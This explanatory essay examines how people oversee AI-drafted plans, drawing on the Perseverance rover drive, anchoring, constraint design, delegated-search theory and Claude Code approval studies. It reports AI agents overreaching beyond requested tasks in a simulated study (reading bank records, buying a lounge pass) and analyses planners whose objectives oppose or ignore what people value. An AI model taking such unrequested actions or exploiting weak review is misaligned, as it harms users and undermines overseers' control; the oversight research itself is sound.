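In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a route drafted by AI to drive the Perseverance rover on Mars. A signal takes about 20 minutes to get there, so nobody can steer the rover from Earth in real time. Human drivers normally plot a series of waypoints and send the whole route in advance. A mistake can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

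Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, plotted the waypoints for the Perseverance rover's first AI-planned drive on Mars. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used images taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

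The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, which tracked more than 500,000 variables to predict its position and any hazards. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. At one point the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen, which showed the ripples more clearly, so they divided that part of the route more finely. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

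The drivers contributed to the route that the rover followed, so JPL's description of it as created "without the input of human route planners" is true only of the draft. It is unclear whether the simulation covered the drivers' changes. In Anthropic's account, the simulation came before the drivers' review, while JPL says only that the engineers ran it before sending the commands.

The drivers' edit shows what a person can add, because it was based on evidence that the planner lacked. But two successful drives cannot show how reliably drivers would catch a dangerous draft, since neither draft seems to have contained a serious fault. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Anthropic expects operators to use the time saved for more drives, which would also give them more drafts to review.

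### Anchoring on the draft

People who start from someone else's answer tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The number on the wheel was irrelevant, but the median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

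An AI's draft is a far better starting point than a number on a wheel, so staying close to it is often sensible. Suppose a dispatcher has to decide how far a route should stay from a storm, and moves the AI's figure some fraction *k* of the way towards the figure they would have chosen alone:

final figure = draft + *k* × (own figure − draft)

If the AI's errors and the dispatcher's are independent and average out to zero, the best value of *k* is σ²(AI) / (σ²(AI) + σ²(dispatcher)), where σ is the typical size of each one's errors. If the dispatcher's typical error is twice the AI's, the best *k* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, which makes the typical error about 11% smaller than the AI's alone.

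The habit that works best on ordinary drafts does badly when the AI makes a serious mistake. If the draft passes 20 miles from a storm when it should pass 40 miles away, a dispatcher who would have chosen 40 when working alone moves the route to only 24, which leaves four fifths of the mistake in place. A better policy is to change most drafts very little and make a large change when there is a specific reason for one, such as a photograph that the AI has not seen.

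Anchoring can also affect which kinds of plan people consider. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who saw a finished route overlooked a choice that others noticed when they drew the route leg by leg. In the writing experiment, Hosanagar and Ahn measured how similar the stories in each group were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Stories written without AI scored 0.65, those based on students' own outlines 0.71, the copilot group's 0.74 and the confirmation group's 0.78. An individual writer may not notice this similarity, because the AI's idea can be new to them even if it has offered everyone else much the same one.

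As a precaution, people can sketch a rough plan before opening the draft, so that they have something to compare it with. Designers can also add prompts that make reviewers question a plan. Both take time, and people can anchor on their own sketch as well as on the AI's draft.

### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure of oversight

Organisations can easily count edits, and may be too quick to treat them as evidence that people are reviewing the AI's work. A common measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, and edit distance was one of the usual measures. In live trials, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used.

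Edit distance is useful for estimating how much work a draft saves. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply. But the measure ignores how much each change matters. Changing a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg deletes one character, while rewriting a greeting may change thirty.

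A reviewer who studies a sound draft carefully and approves it makes no edits, and neither does one who never reads it. Heavy editing can be harmful, as it was for the people who deleted steps from perfect plans. It is more informative to grade each plan before and after editing, and to count the faults that the reviewer repaired and the faults they introduced. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 drafts, 10 of which are flawed:

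| Reviewer | Drafts changed | Flawed drafts repaired (of 10) | Sound drafts damaged (of 90) | Sound plans at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent editor | 60 | 2 | 9 | 83 |
| Occasional editor | 9 | 8 | 0 | 98 |

The frequent editor changes more than six times as many drafts but leaves fewer sound plans than the 90 the AI produced alone. In live use, nobody knows which drafts are flawed, so an organisation would have to grade a random sample of them. The sample should include drafts the reviewer approved unchanged, since any with faults the reviewer missed completely will be among those.

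## Setting constraints and letting the AI complete the plan

People who set constraints do so before a plan exists, unlike those who edit a draft or choose from a menu. This can save them a lot of reading, but the plan may turn out badly in any respect they forgot to mention.

### Four kinds of constraint

Suppose a flight could take any of five routes around a storm, and the planner returns the one with the shortest delay unless the dispatcher asks for something else. The comfort score runs from 0 to 100.

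| Route | Closest distance to storm | Delay | Comfort score | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 miles | 8 min | 100 | North |
| B | 45 miles | 14 min | 40 | North |
| C | 60 miles | 22 min | 85 | North |
| D | 50 miles | 17 min | 50 | South |
| E | 75 miles | 30 min | 100 | South |

With no constraints, the planner returns route A. The dispatcher can change that in four ways:

- A *hard limit* is a condition that a plan either meets or breaks. A minimum distance of 40 miles from the storm rules out A, so the planner returns B.
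- A *minimum score* puts a floor under a rating of quality. If the dispatcher also requires a comfort score of at least 80, only C and E remain, and the planner returns C.
- *Weights* set how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, and rule nothing out. Among the routes that stay 40 miles away, the planner returns B if ten points of comfort are worth one minute of delay, C if they are worth four minutes and E if they are worth six.
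- A *fixed part* is a piece of the plan that the planner must keep. A dispatcher who knows that an airport to the north is about to close can fix a southern first turn. With the 40-mile limit still in place, the planner returns D.

No weighting of comfort against delay would have produced D, because B or C always scores better. The dispatcher wanted D for a reason unrelated to either goal.

Weights are hard to set because a small change can make the planner choose a very different plan. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of an AI that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant, and that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, its best plan is to serve as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Giving a goal some weight therefore doesn't guarantee that the plan will achieve any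 of it, but setting a minimum score does.

Hard limits are cruder, because a 40-mile limit rejects a route that passes 39 miles from the storm, however much time it saves. Keeping further away usually adds delay, so a planner that minimises delay will tend to choose routes right at the limit. A dispatcher who would be uneasy about a route at 40 miles should set the limit higher.

### When no plan meets every constraint

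Suppose the dispatcher requires a route at least 40 miles from the storm, with a delay of at most 20 minutes, a comfort score of at least 80 and an hour of spare fuel. All five routes leave enough fuel, but none meets all of the other three conditions. If the planner reports only that it found nothing, the dispatcher has to guess which condition to change. It would be worse for the planner to drop a condition silently, because the fastest result would be route A, which passes 20 miles from the storm.

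*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses two concepts that a good report can build on. A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a group of requirements that no plan can meet together, though dropping any one would make it possible to meet the others. Here it consists of distance, delay and comfort; fuel is not part of the conflict. A *minimal correction set* is a group of requirements that the person could drop to make a plan possible, with none dropped unnecessarily. Here, dropping any one of the three would be enough.

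In their own example, parents planning a family's afternoon want to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both happen in the evening. If a parent asks how to find time to cook, the system answers that they would have to cancel the match and doesn't mention shopping. In a pilot study, people without training struggled to think of questions like this, so the researchers added a feature that suggests some.

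Dropping a whole requirement often gives up more than necessary. A planner can also report the smallest change that would work:

| Smallest change | Route it allows |
|---|---|
| Allow a delay of 22 minutes instead of 20 | C |
| Accept a comfort score of 50 instead of 80 | D |
| Pass 20 miles from the storm instead of 40 | A |

Most dispatchers would accept two more minutes of delay, but if the message only named the three conflicting limits, they could not know that two minutes was enough.

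*A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) describes a similar system for people ordering cloud computing services. If a customer asks for a type of network link that cannot connect computers in different regions, a language model suggests using another type of link or putting the computers in the same region. The customer chooses, and the system checks the revised request again, because a request can contain several conflicts and fixing one may leave others.

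The number of possible corrections can grow exponentially with the number of requirements, so the system has to choose which ones to show. As with any short menu, that choice gives the system some influence over the result.

### A threshold for a planner with different interests

So far the planner has tried to give the dispatcher the best route the constraints allow. A minimum score can also protect a person from a planner that is pursuing something else. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, analyse the following procedure, in which the planner could be a person, a company or a program:

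1. The person announces a threshold, the least value that they will accept.
2. The planner examines *n* solutions, drawn independently at random. Each has a value to the person and a possibly different value to the planner.
3. Among the solutions that meet the threshold, the planner proposes its own favourite.
4. The person checks the proposal and accepts it if it meets the threshold. If nothing qualifies, both sides get zero.

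With a suitable threshold, the person gets on average at least half of what they would get by examining the same *n* solutions and taking the best. This holds no matter how much the two sides' interests differ. If the two values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Suppose the planner finds five solutions worth 0.15, 0.35, 0.62, 0.78 and 0.91 to the person, and its objective is exactly opposed to theirs. With no threshold, it proposes the one worth 0.15. With a threshold of 0.6, it has to propose the one worth 0.62, which is still worse than the 0.91 solution the person would have chosen.

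If the five values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best averages 5/6 (0.83) and the worst 1/6 (0.17). With a threshold θ, the opposed planner returns an average value of θ + 1/6 − θ⁵ − θ⁶/6. The table compares this planner with one whose preferences are unrelated to the person's and one whose preferences are identical to the person's.

| Threshold | Chance that nothing qualifies | Opposed planner | Unrelated preferences | Same preferences |
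|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A threshold of 0.6 gives 82% of the best possible result even when the planner does as badly as it can. If the planner shares the person's preferences, the same threshold lowers the result by only 0.04. A much higher threshold does worse with every planner, because the person too often ends up with nothing.

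The proof of the one-half guarantee sets the threshold at the median of the best solution's value, so that something qualifies half the time. Whenever something qualifies, the person gets at least the threshold. For any given solution, there is at least a one-half chance that none of the others qualifies. If the given solution qualifies in that case, the planner has to propose it, and the person also gets the full amount by which it exceeds the threshold. The person can therefore expect at least half the sum of the threshold and all the solutions' expected excesses over it. The best solution's expected value is at most that sum, so the person can expect at least half of the best solution's value.

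In the five-solution example, this rule sets the threshold at 0.87 and the opposed planner returns 0.46, which is more than half of 0.83 but well below 0.68. The median is a safe choice when the distribution could take any shape, but someone who knows the distribution can usually do better.

The argument comes from a problem in which a gambler sees prizes one at a time and has to take or refuse each before seeing the next. By taking the first prize that meets the right threshold, the gambler wins on average at least half as much as a prophet who knows all the prizes in advance. In delegated search, the planner's order of preference takes the place of the order in which the prizes appear.

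The threshold also has to rise with the planner's ability to search. If an opposed planner examines 100 solutions instead of five, it can nearly always find one just above the threshold of 0.6, and the person's average falls from 0.68 to 0.61. Raising the threshold to 0.95 raises the average to 0.95. So a person who keeps the same threshold after switching to a more powerful planner may be worse off.

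### The precedent in economics

Economists had already studied almost the same problem. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), a principal decides which projects an agent may choose from. The principal can check the chosen project but does not know what else was available.

The 2008 working paper by Armstrong and Vickers illustrates this with company mergers. Suppose a firm could make either of two mergers. One would earn the firm 100 and cost consumers 40, for a total gain of 60. The other would earn the firm 70 and benefit consumers by 20, for a total gain of 90. If the regulator allows any merger with a positive total, the firm will choose the first because it earns more from it. If the regulator forbids mergers that hurt consumers, the firm will choose the second, which has the higher total. But if the first merger were the only one possible, the stricter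 rule would lose a gain of 60.

Armstrong and Vickers show that when the agent may have several projects to choose from, the principal should forbid some that are worth having. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worthwhile, and the agent may then pick one that is much better for the principal. Under fairly general conditions, the rules should become stricter as the agent gets more options, which matches the example with 100 solutions. The rules should sometimes be looser if the agent needs encouragement to search at all.

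### What the guarantee assumes

Above all, the person must be able to verify what a proposal is worth to them. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also assume that the planner can propose only solutions it has actually found, and that the person knows how many solutions the planner examined. To choose the threshold, the person also needs to know how the solutions' values are distributed.

*Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extends the result to solutions with many parts, such as a team of new employees who must cover a set of skills between them. This brings the theory closer to planning, although it assumes that a solution's value is the sum of its parts' values. Bechtel and Dughmi defend the assumption that proposals can be verified by arguing that they often come with proof that is easy to check, such as an applicant's CV. A plan may not come with such proof. Reviewers' scores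 for AI-written research ideas barely correlated with how well the ideas worked, so a threshold on those scores would have guaranteed very little.

The value of zero for rejecting everything is easier to adapt. If the dispatcher falls back on their own route, worth 0.5, the threshold of 0.6 returns 0.72 on average instead of 0.68.

Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, drop the assumption that the person knows the distribution and look for the rule that minimises the person's worst-case regret. When the agent proposes a single project, the person accepts it for certain if it is good enough for them. If it is not, the chance of acceptance falls as the project's value to the agent rises. Unlike Kleinberg and Kleinberg's simple threshold, this rule requires the person to know how much the project is worth to the agent, which may be hard to establish for an AI system.

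### What the constraints leave out

A threshold protects the dispatcher only on the quality it applies to. Suppose each route has a score for efficiency, which the dispatcher can check, and a score for how well it would cope with a wrong forecast, which no constraint covers. The two scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The dispatcher requires an efficiency of at least 0.6, and an opposed planner proposes the qualifying route that would cope worst.

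With five routes to choose from, the proposed route scores 0.35 on average for coping with a wrong forecast, compared with 0.5 for a route picked at random. With 100 routes, the average falls to 0.02, so a more powerful search makes the result worse. The dispatcher has no sign that anything is wrong, because every accepted route meets the efficiency requirement.

This can happen even if the planner is not hostile. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI that optimises only some of the things people care about, when all of them compete for the same resources. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100.

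Suppose the system starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers tell it to improve only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. This helps at first, and if all four scores are 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1. The designers are now worse off than when they started, although both scores they asked for have risen sevenfold.

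Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles on a final state, everything the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof assumes that giving up some of an unmentioned quality always allows more of a mentioned one. Flight plans involve many such trade-offs. For example, a planner can often shorten a delay by using up spare fuel or passing closer to a storm. Minimums for spare fuel and distance from storms would keep both at acceptable levels, but would not protect qualities that nobody thought to list.

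Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is for people to revise the objective as they see its effects. With plans, this means looking at the first result, adding any missing constraints and asking again. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien write that users can usually identify a missing constraint when a schedule puts an activity somewhere impossible. The pilots who set limits on turbulence and rain had no such clue, because the dangerous route looked fine on the forecast map.

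### Planning a rover's day on Mars

NASA relied on constraints to plan the work of Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. For each Martian day, the team had 19.5 hours to study new data, decide what the rover should do next and prepare the commands. Scientists asked for more observations than would fit, so that the rover would not waste capacity. An operator built the schedule with MAPGEN, a planning program that enforced the safety rules, the limits on resources and the scientists' requirements, such as leaving at least 30 minutes between certain measurements.

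In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe the program they built. Operators could have it plan everything, add only the observations they selected, or place a single activity near a time they chose. Planning everything produced schedules with nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it. They had to explain and defend each plan to scientists and mission specialists, and the automatic plans had no intuitive structure. These plans also did poorly on qualities that nobody had managed to encode, such as a sensible pattern of resource use.

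Operators preferred to add a few observations at a time. The final plans were similar to the automatic ones, but the operators understood them better and could adjust them as they went. If they moved one activity, the program moved others to satisfy every constraint, changing the previous schedule as little as possible. This suggests that people can join in planning in small steps without losing much of the program's ability, although Bresina and colleagues do not measure how much is lost.

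The program's main weakness in letting people express preferences was that almost all the constraints it accepted were hard limits. A scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not specify that close to noon would be best. Operators could get closer to what they wanted by repeatedly tightening and loosening the limits, but this took too long. They also wanted to lock parts of a plan so that the program could not change them.

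The program's explanations of conflicts were also a problem. When an activity would not fit, it could list hundreds of conflicting constraints, because it included its own decisions about the order of other activities. Operators found the explanations useful when they edited constraints, but not when they built a plan. Bresina and colleagues worked on summarising long chains of constraints as single steps, which typically made the list ten times shorter.

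The later Perseverance rover has a tool for this called Crosscheck, which Agrawal and colleagues describe. It works out when each kind of constraint would allow an activity. If every kind allows some time on its own, Crosscheck tries them in pairs, then in threes and so on, until it finds the smallest combination that leaves no time. In realistic plans, it never needed more than three kinds. In one case, an activity required the rover's drill to be stowed and no earlier activity had stowed it. A shortage of energy may have no single cause, so for those failures Crosscheck lists the earlier activities that used the most.

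In weekly tests before the landing, the planners could usually tell from these notes what to change. That tests whether people can get a schedule to work, but not whether they would notice a schedule that met every constraint and was still a bad idea.

### Standing rules for an AI agent

People can also set constraints on what an AI agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two other arrangements. In the experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

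One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

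| | Approve each action | AI model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), but felt just as much in control. The 14.5-point gap between the rules and the AI reviewer was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

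Only 15 of the group's 245 cases of overreach went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so 199 cases came back to them for a decision, and they approved 133. If they had approved these cases at the same 40% rate as the people who decided everything case by case, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, about the same share as those people did.

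It is unclear why they approved so much more. Approval fatigue probably doesn't explain it, because they received fewer requests than the people who approved each action. People who chose "never" did not see the actions they had ruled out, so those who did see them may have been more lenient to begin with. That could explain some of the difference in approval rates, but not the lower share of overreach blocked, which counts everyone in the group. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

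The clearest missed opportunity was the rule on private information. None of the tasks required the agent to read any, so "never" would have stopped two cases of overreach without blocking any necessary action. Ten people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Those 23 then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages. When they wrote the rule, they did not know that no task would need such access. In the other categories, "never" blocked 11 actions across the group that the tasks required.

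Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the person would have welcomed it. When a proposed call to the airport to confirm the flight was referred back to 31 people under their rules, all of them approved it, as did 88% of the group that approved each action. The day was simulated, so nobody's money or data was at risk. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was 25 points when these later recruits were excluded.

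The experiment tested permissions for single actions, not constraints on whole plans. A person reading a complete plan could see that buying a lounge pass was unrelated to the task, or that reading bank records served no later step. A planner that knows the rules in advance can also look for another way to reach the goal, whereas the agent in the experiment followed a script. But if a constraint requires the AI to ask the person, the result still depends on how well the person judges what the AI proposes, whether that is a single action or a whole plan.

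Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while asking about new ones. Such rules work only if the software correctly identifies the actions they cover. In a separate test, a language model sorted software tools into categories from their descriptions. A "never" rule based on that sorting would have let through 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category.

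## Preventing and detecting approval without scrutiny

Menus, drafts and constraints that send decisions back to a person all rely on that person to notice a bad plan. Reviewers tend to pay less attention over time, even when they want to do the job well and the planner has no hidden aims. Organisations can easily miss this change because a reviewer who has stopped reading approves almost the same plans as one who reads everything.

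### Why reviewers stop looking

Checking takes time on every plan but helps only with the bad ones. Suppose a check takes a dispatcher five minutes, finds 60% of bad routes and saves an hour of delay each time it finds one. If one route in five is bad, a check saves 7.2 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If the planner improves until only one route in twenty is bad, the same check saves 1.8 minutes on average and still takes five.

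If delay is the only risk, a dispatcher who stops checking at that point is acting sensibly. But suppose one route in a thousand would put the aircraft in danger. Catching one such route would take about 1,700 checks on average, or 140 hours of work. That may well be worth it to the passengers, but the dispatcher would spend nearly all of those hours finding nothing.

An employer could pay a bonus for each fault caught, but the bonus has to grow as faults become rarer. If a check costs the dispatcher $2 worth of effort, the bonus has to be at least $33 when one plan in ten is bad and $333 when one in a hundred is. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon explains that workers put in less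 effort because they expect careful review to find nothing.

Rare faults are harder to spot even for people who are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests that people can make worse decisions with a better AI. He asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one.

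Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee an AI by practising the work that the AI now does. A dispatcher who has not planned a route for two years might read every suggestion carefully and still miss a fault.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied when it makes sense to approve a proposal without checking it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who always signs what a better-informed subordinate proposes has only formal authority.

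In their model, the manager can pay to investigate the possible projects. If the investigation succeeds, the manager picks their own favourite. If it fails, the manager approves whatever the subordinate proposes. This is rational because some projects would be disastrous, so choosing blindly is dangerous, and the two sides' interests overlap enough for the proposal to be better than nothing. The manager's expected result is:

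*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − cost of investigating

Here *E* is the chance that the manager learns enough to choose, *e* is the chance that the subordinate does, and *B* is what the manager's favourite project is worth to the manager. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to the manager, where *α* is a fraction that measures how closely their interests match.

Suppose a dispatcher's favourite route is worth 100 points, the AI finds its own favourite 90% of the time, and investigating uses up 50 × *E*² points. The best value of *E* is then 1 − 0.9*α*.

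| | Interests nearly match (*α* = 0.95) | Interests differ (*α* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance of investigating successfully | 14.5% | 55% |
| Result without investigating | 85.5 | 45.0 |
| Result with the best amount of investigating | 86.6 | 60.1 |

By leaving the decision to the AI instead of investigating, the dispatcher loses only about one point when their interests nearly match, but 15 points when their interests differ.

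The dispatcher may not know which case they are in. If they investigate at the 14.5% rate because they believe the AI's objective matches theirs, but *α* is 0.5, the result is 51.9, about eight points below the best they could do. They are unlikely to discover the mistake if they approve plans routinely, because they rarely learn what the better route would have been.

Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates look harder for good projects when their manager is less likely to overrule them, which is a reason to leave them alone. This reason is weaker for an AI planner, because software does not lose motivation when people overrule it.

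### Why approval rates mislead

An approval rate is easy to collect but is a poor measure of how well people are checking. If 95% of plans are good, a careful reviewer approves about 95% of them, only five percentage points fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without checking. A month of slightly better plans could also produce a difference that small.

Two reviewers can even have the same approval rate when one of them is not reading. Suppose each receives 200 plans, of which 10 are bad:

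| Reviewer | Good plans rejected | Bad plans rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 2 | 8 | 95% | 0.8 |
| Rejects 10 plans at random | 9.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 95% | 0.05 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Setting a target for rejections would therefore not help, because a reviewer could meet it without reading anything.

### A test with planted faults

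An organisation can tell such reviewers apart by planting faults, as follows:

1. Collect realistic faults, for example from past incidents. Include missing steps and steps in the wrong order as well as incorrect ones. Have a second expert confirm that each fault matters and that a reviewer could find it with the information on the screen.
2. Mix the faulty plans into ordinary work at random points, including late in a shift. Tell reviewers that tests happen but not when, and make sure that the system will not carry out a faulty plan if someone approves it.
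3. Count a catch only if the reviewer repairs the fault or rejects the plan because of it. Also record how many sound plans they reject or damage.
4. Give comparable tasks to people working without the AI and to the AI working alone.
5. Carry out or simulate the plans from all three arrangements. Ask people who do not know where each plan came from to score the results.

The first three steps measure the catch rate, and the last two measure capability recovered. The joint score should come from ordinary plans, since the planted faults would lower it.

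If one plan in a hundred is normally bad but a test plants a fault in one plan in five, reviewers will find faults more often than usual and may stay more alert. The test will then overstate the share of faults they normally catch. Planting faults at the natural rate avoids this, but a test with 20 planted faults would then require 2,000 plans.

Another option is to keep planting faults, so that reviewers always work under test conditions. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The planted faults may also keep reviewers alert, because they find something often enough to make looking worthwhile.

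### How many faults a test needs

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 faults has a measured catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. This result could therefore come from someone who misses most faults or from someone who catches four in five.

| Faults caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
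| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

Even a perfect score on 20 faults is consistent with missing one in six.

Comparing two designs takes even more faults. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 faults with a draft and 16 of 20 with a menu. A gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even if the designs were equally good (Fisher's exact test). Reliably detecting a true difference between catch rates of 60% and 80% takes about 80 faults per design.

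In these figures, every fault counts as a separate piece of evidence. Twenty faults shown to one dispatcher on one afternoon reveal much less about the whole team than about that dispatcher on that day. Spreading the faults over many people and several weeks is better.

### What happens with deployed agents

The largest test of this kind involved Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, which used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

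Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That could mean nearly all the commands were safe. To find out, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about, and approving the command had no effect.

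Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command (95% interval about 12% to 16%). People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with fatigue, but people who get through 50 requests may also tend to click quickly.

An automated classifier caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the total to 943, a gain of less than one percentage point.

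Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. The announcement also does not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test, so the 89% is hard to judge. At Gusto, a company that uses the automatic mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action.

The automatic mode also did better in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

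People seem to respond differently to whole plans than to single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Plans give users more to judge and come up less often. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, though, because they may reject a sound plan after changing their minds about what they want.

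A request to run one command may also leave out what the user needs to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an ordinary-looking command to build a program, which could secretly read the user's private login key if the project contains malicious code. Nothing in the request would show this. They propose instead letting the agent work on a provisional copy of the files and having the user review all the actual changes once at the end.

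Many users have already stopped approving actions one at a time. In an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching and interrupting, but the figures do not show whether they interrupted when they needed to.

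A record of approvals is also a poor guide to what someone wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also suggest letting people say whether they are refusing a single action or the whole approach. Writing rules in advance does not solve the problem either. In the standing-rules experiment, people approved two thirds of the overreach that was referred to them under their own rules.

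People can also supervise an agent before or after it acts. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, examines deciding beforehand what the agent may do, watching it work and auditing the results. It concludes that all three are necessary and that each has limits.

### Questions that make people examine a plan

Designers can also make people think about a plan before they approve it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed five AI-written plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Each plan came with a draft based on it. Three of the plans had planted faults: one had an incorrect step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

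Everyone first rated how ready the plan and draft were. One group then just clicked a button to continue. A second picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A third picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth answered both kinds of question. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted fault.

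The table shows the main statistically significant differences. Cramér's V measures the strength of a relationship from 0 to 1, and 0.1 usually counts as small.

| Comparison | Result | p | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions or what-if questions | People asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| Assumptions or what-if questions | People asked about assumptions were more often right about whether a plan had a fault | 0.04 | 0.12 |
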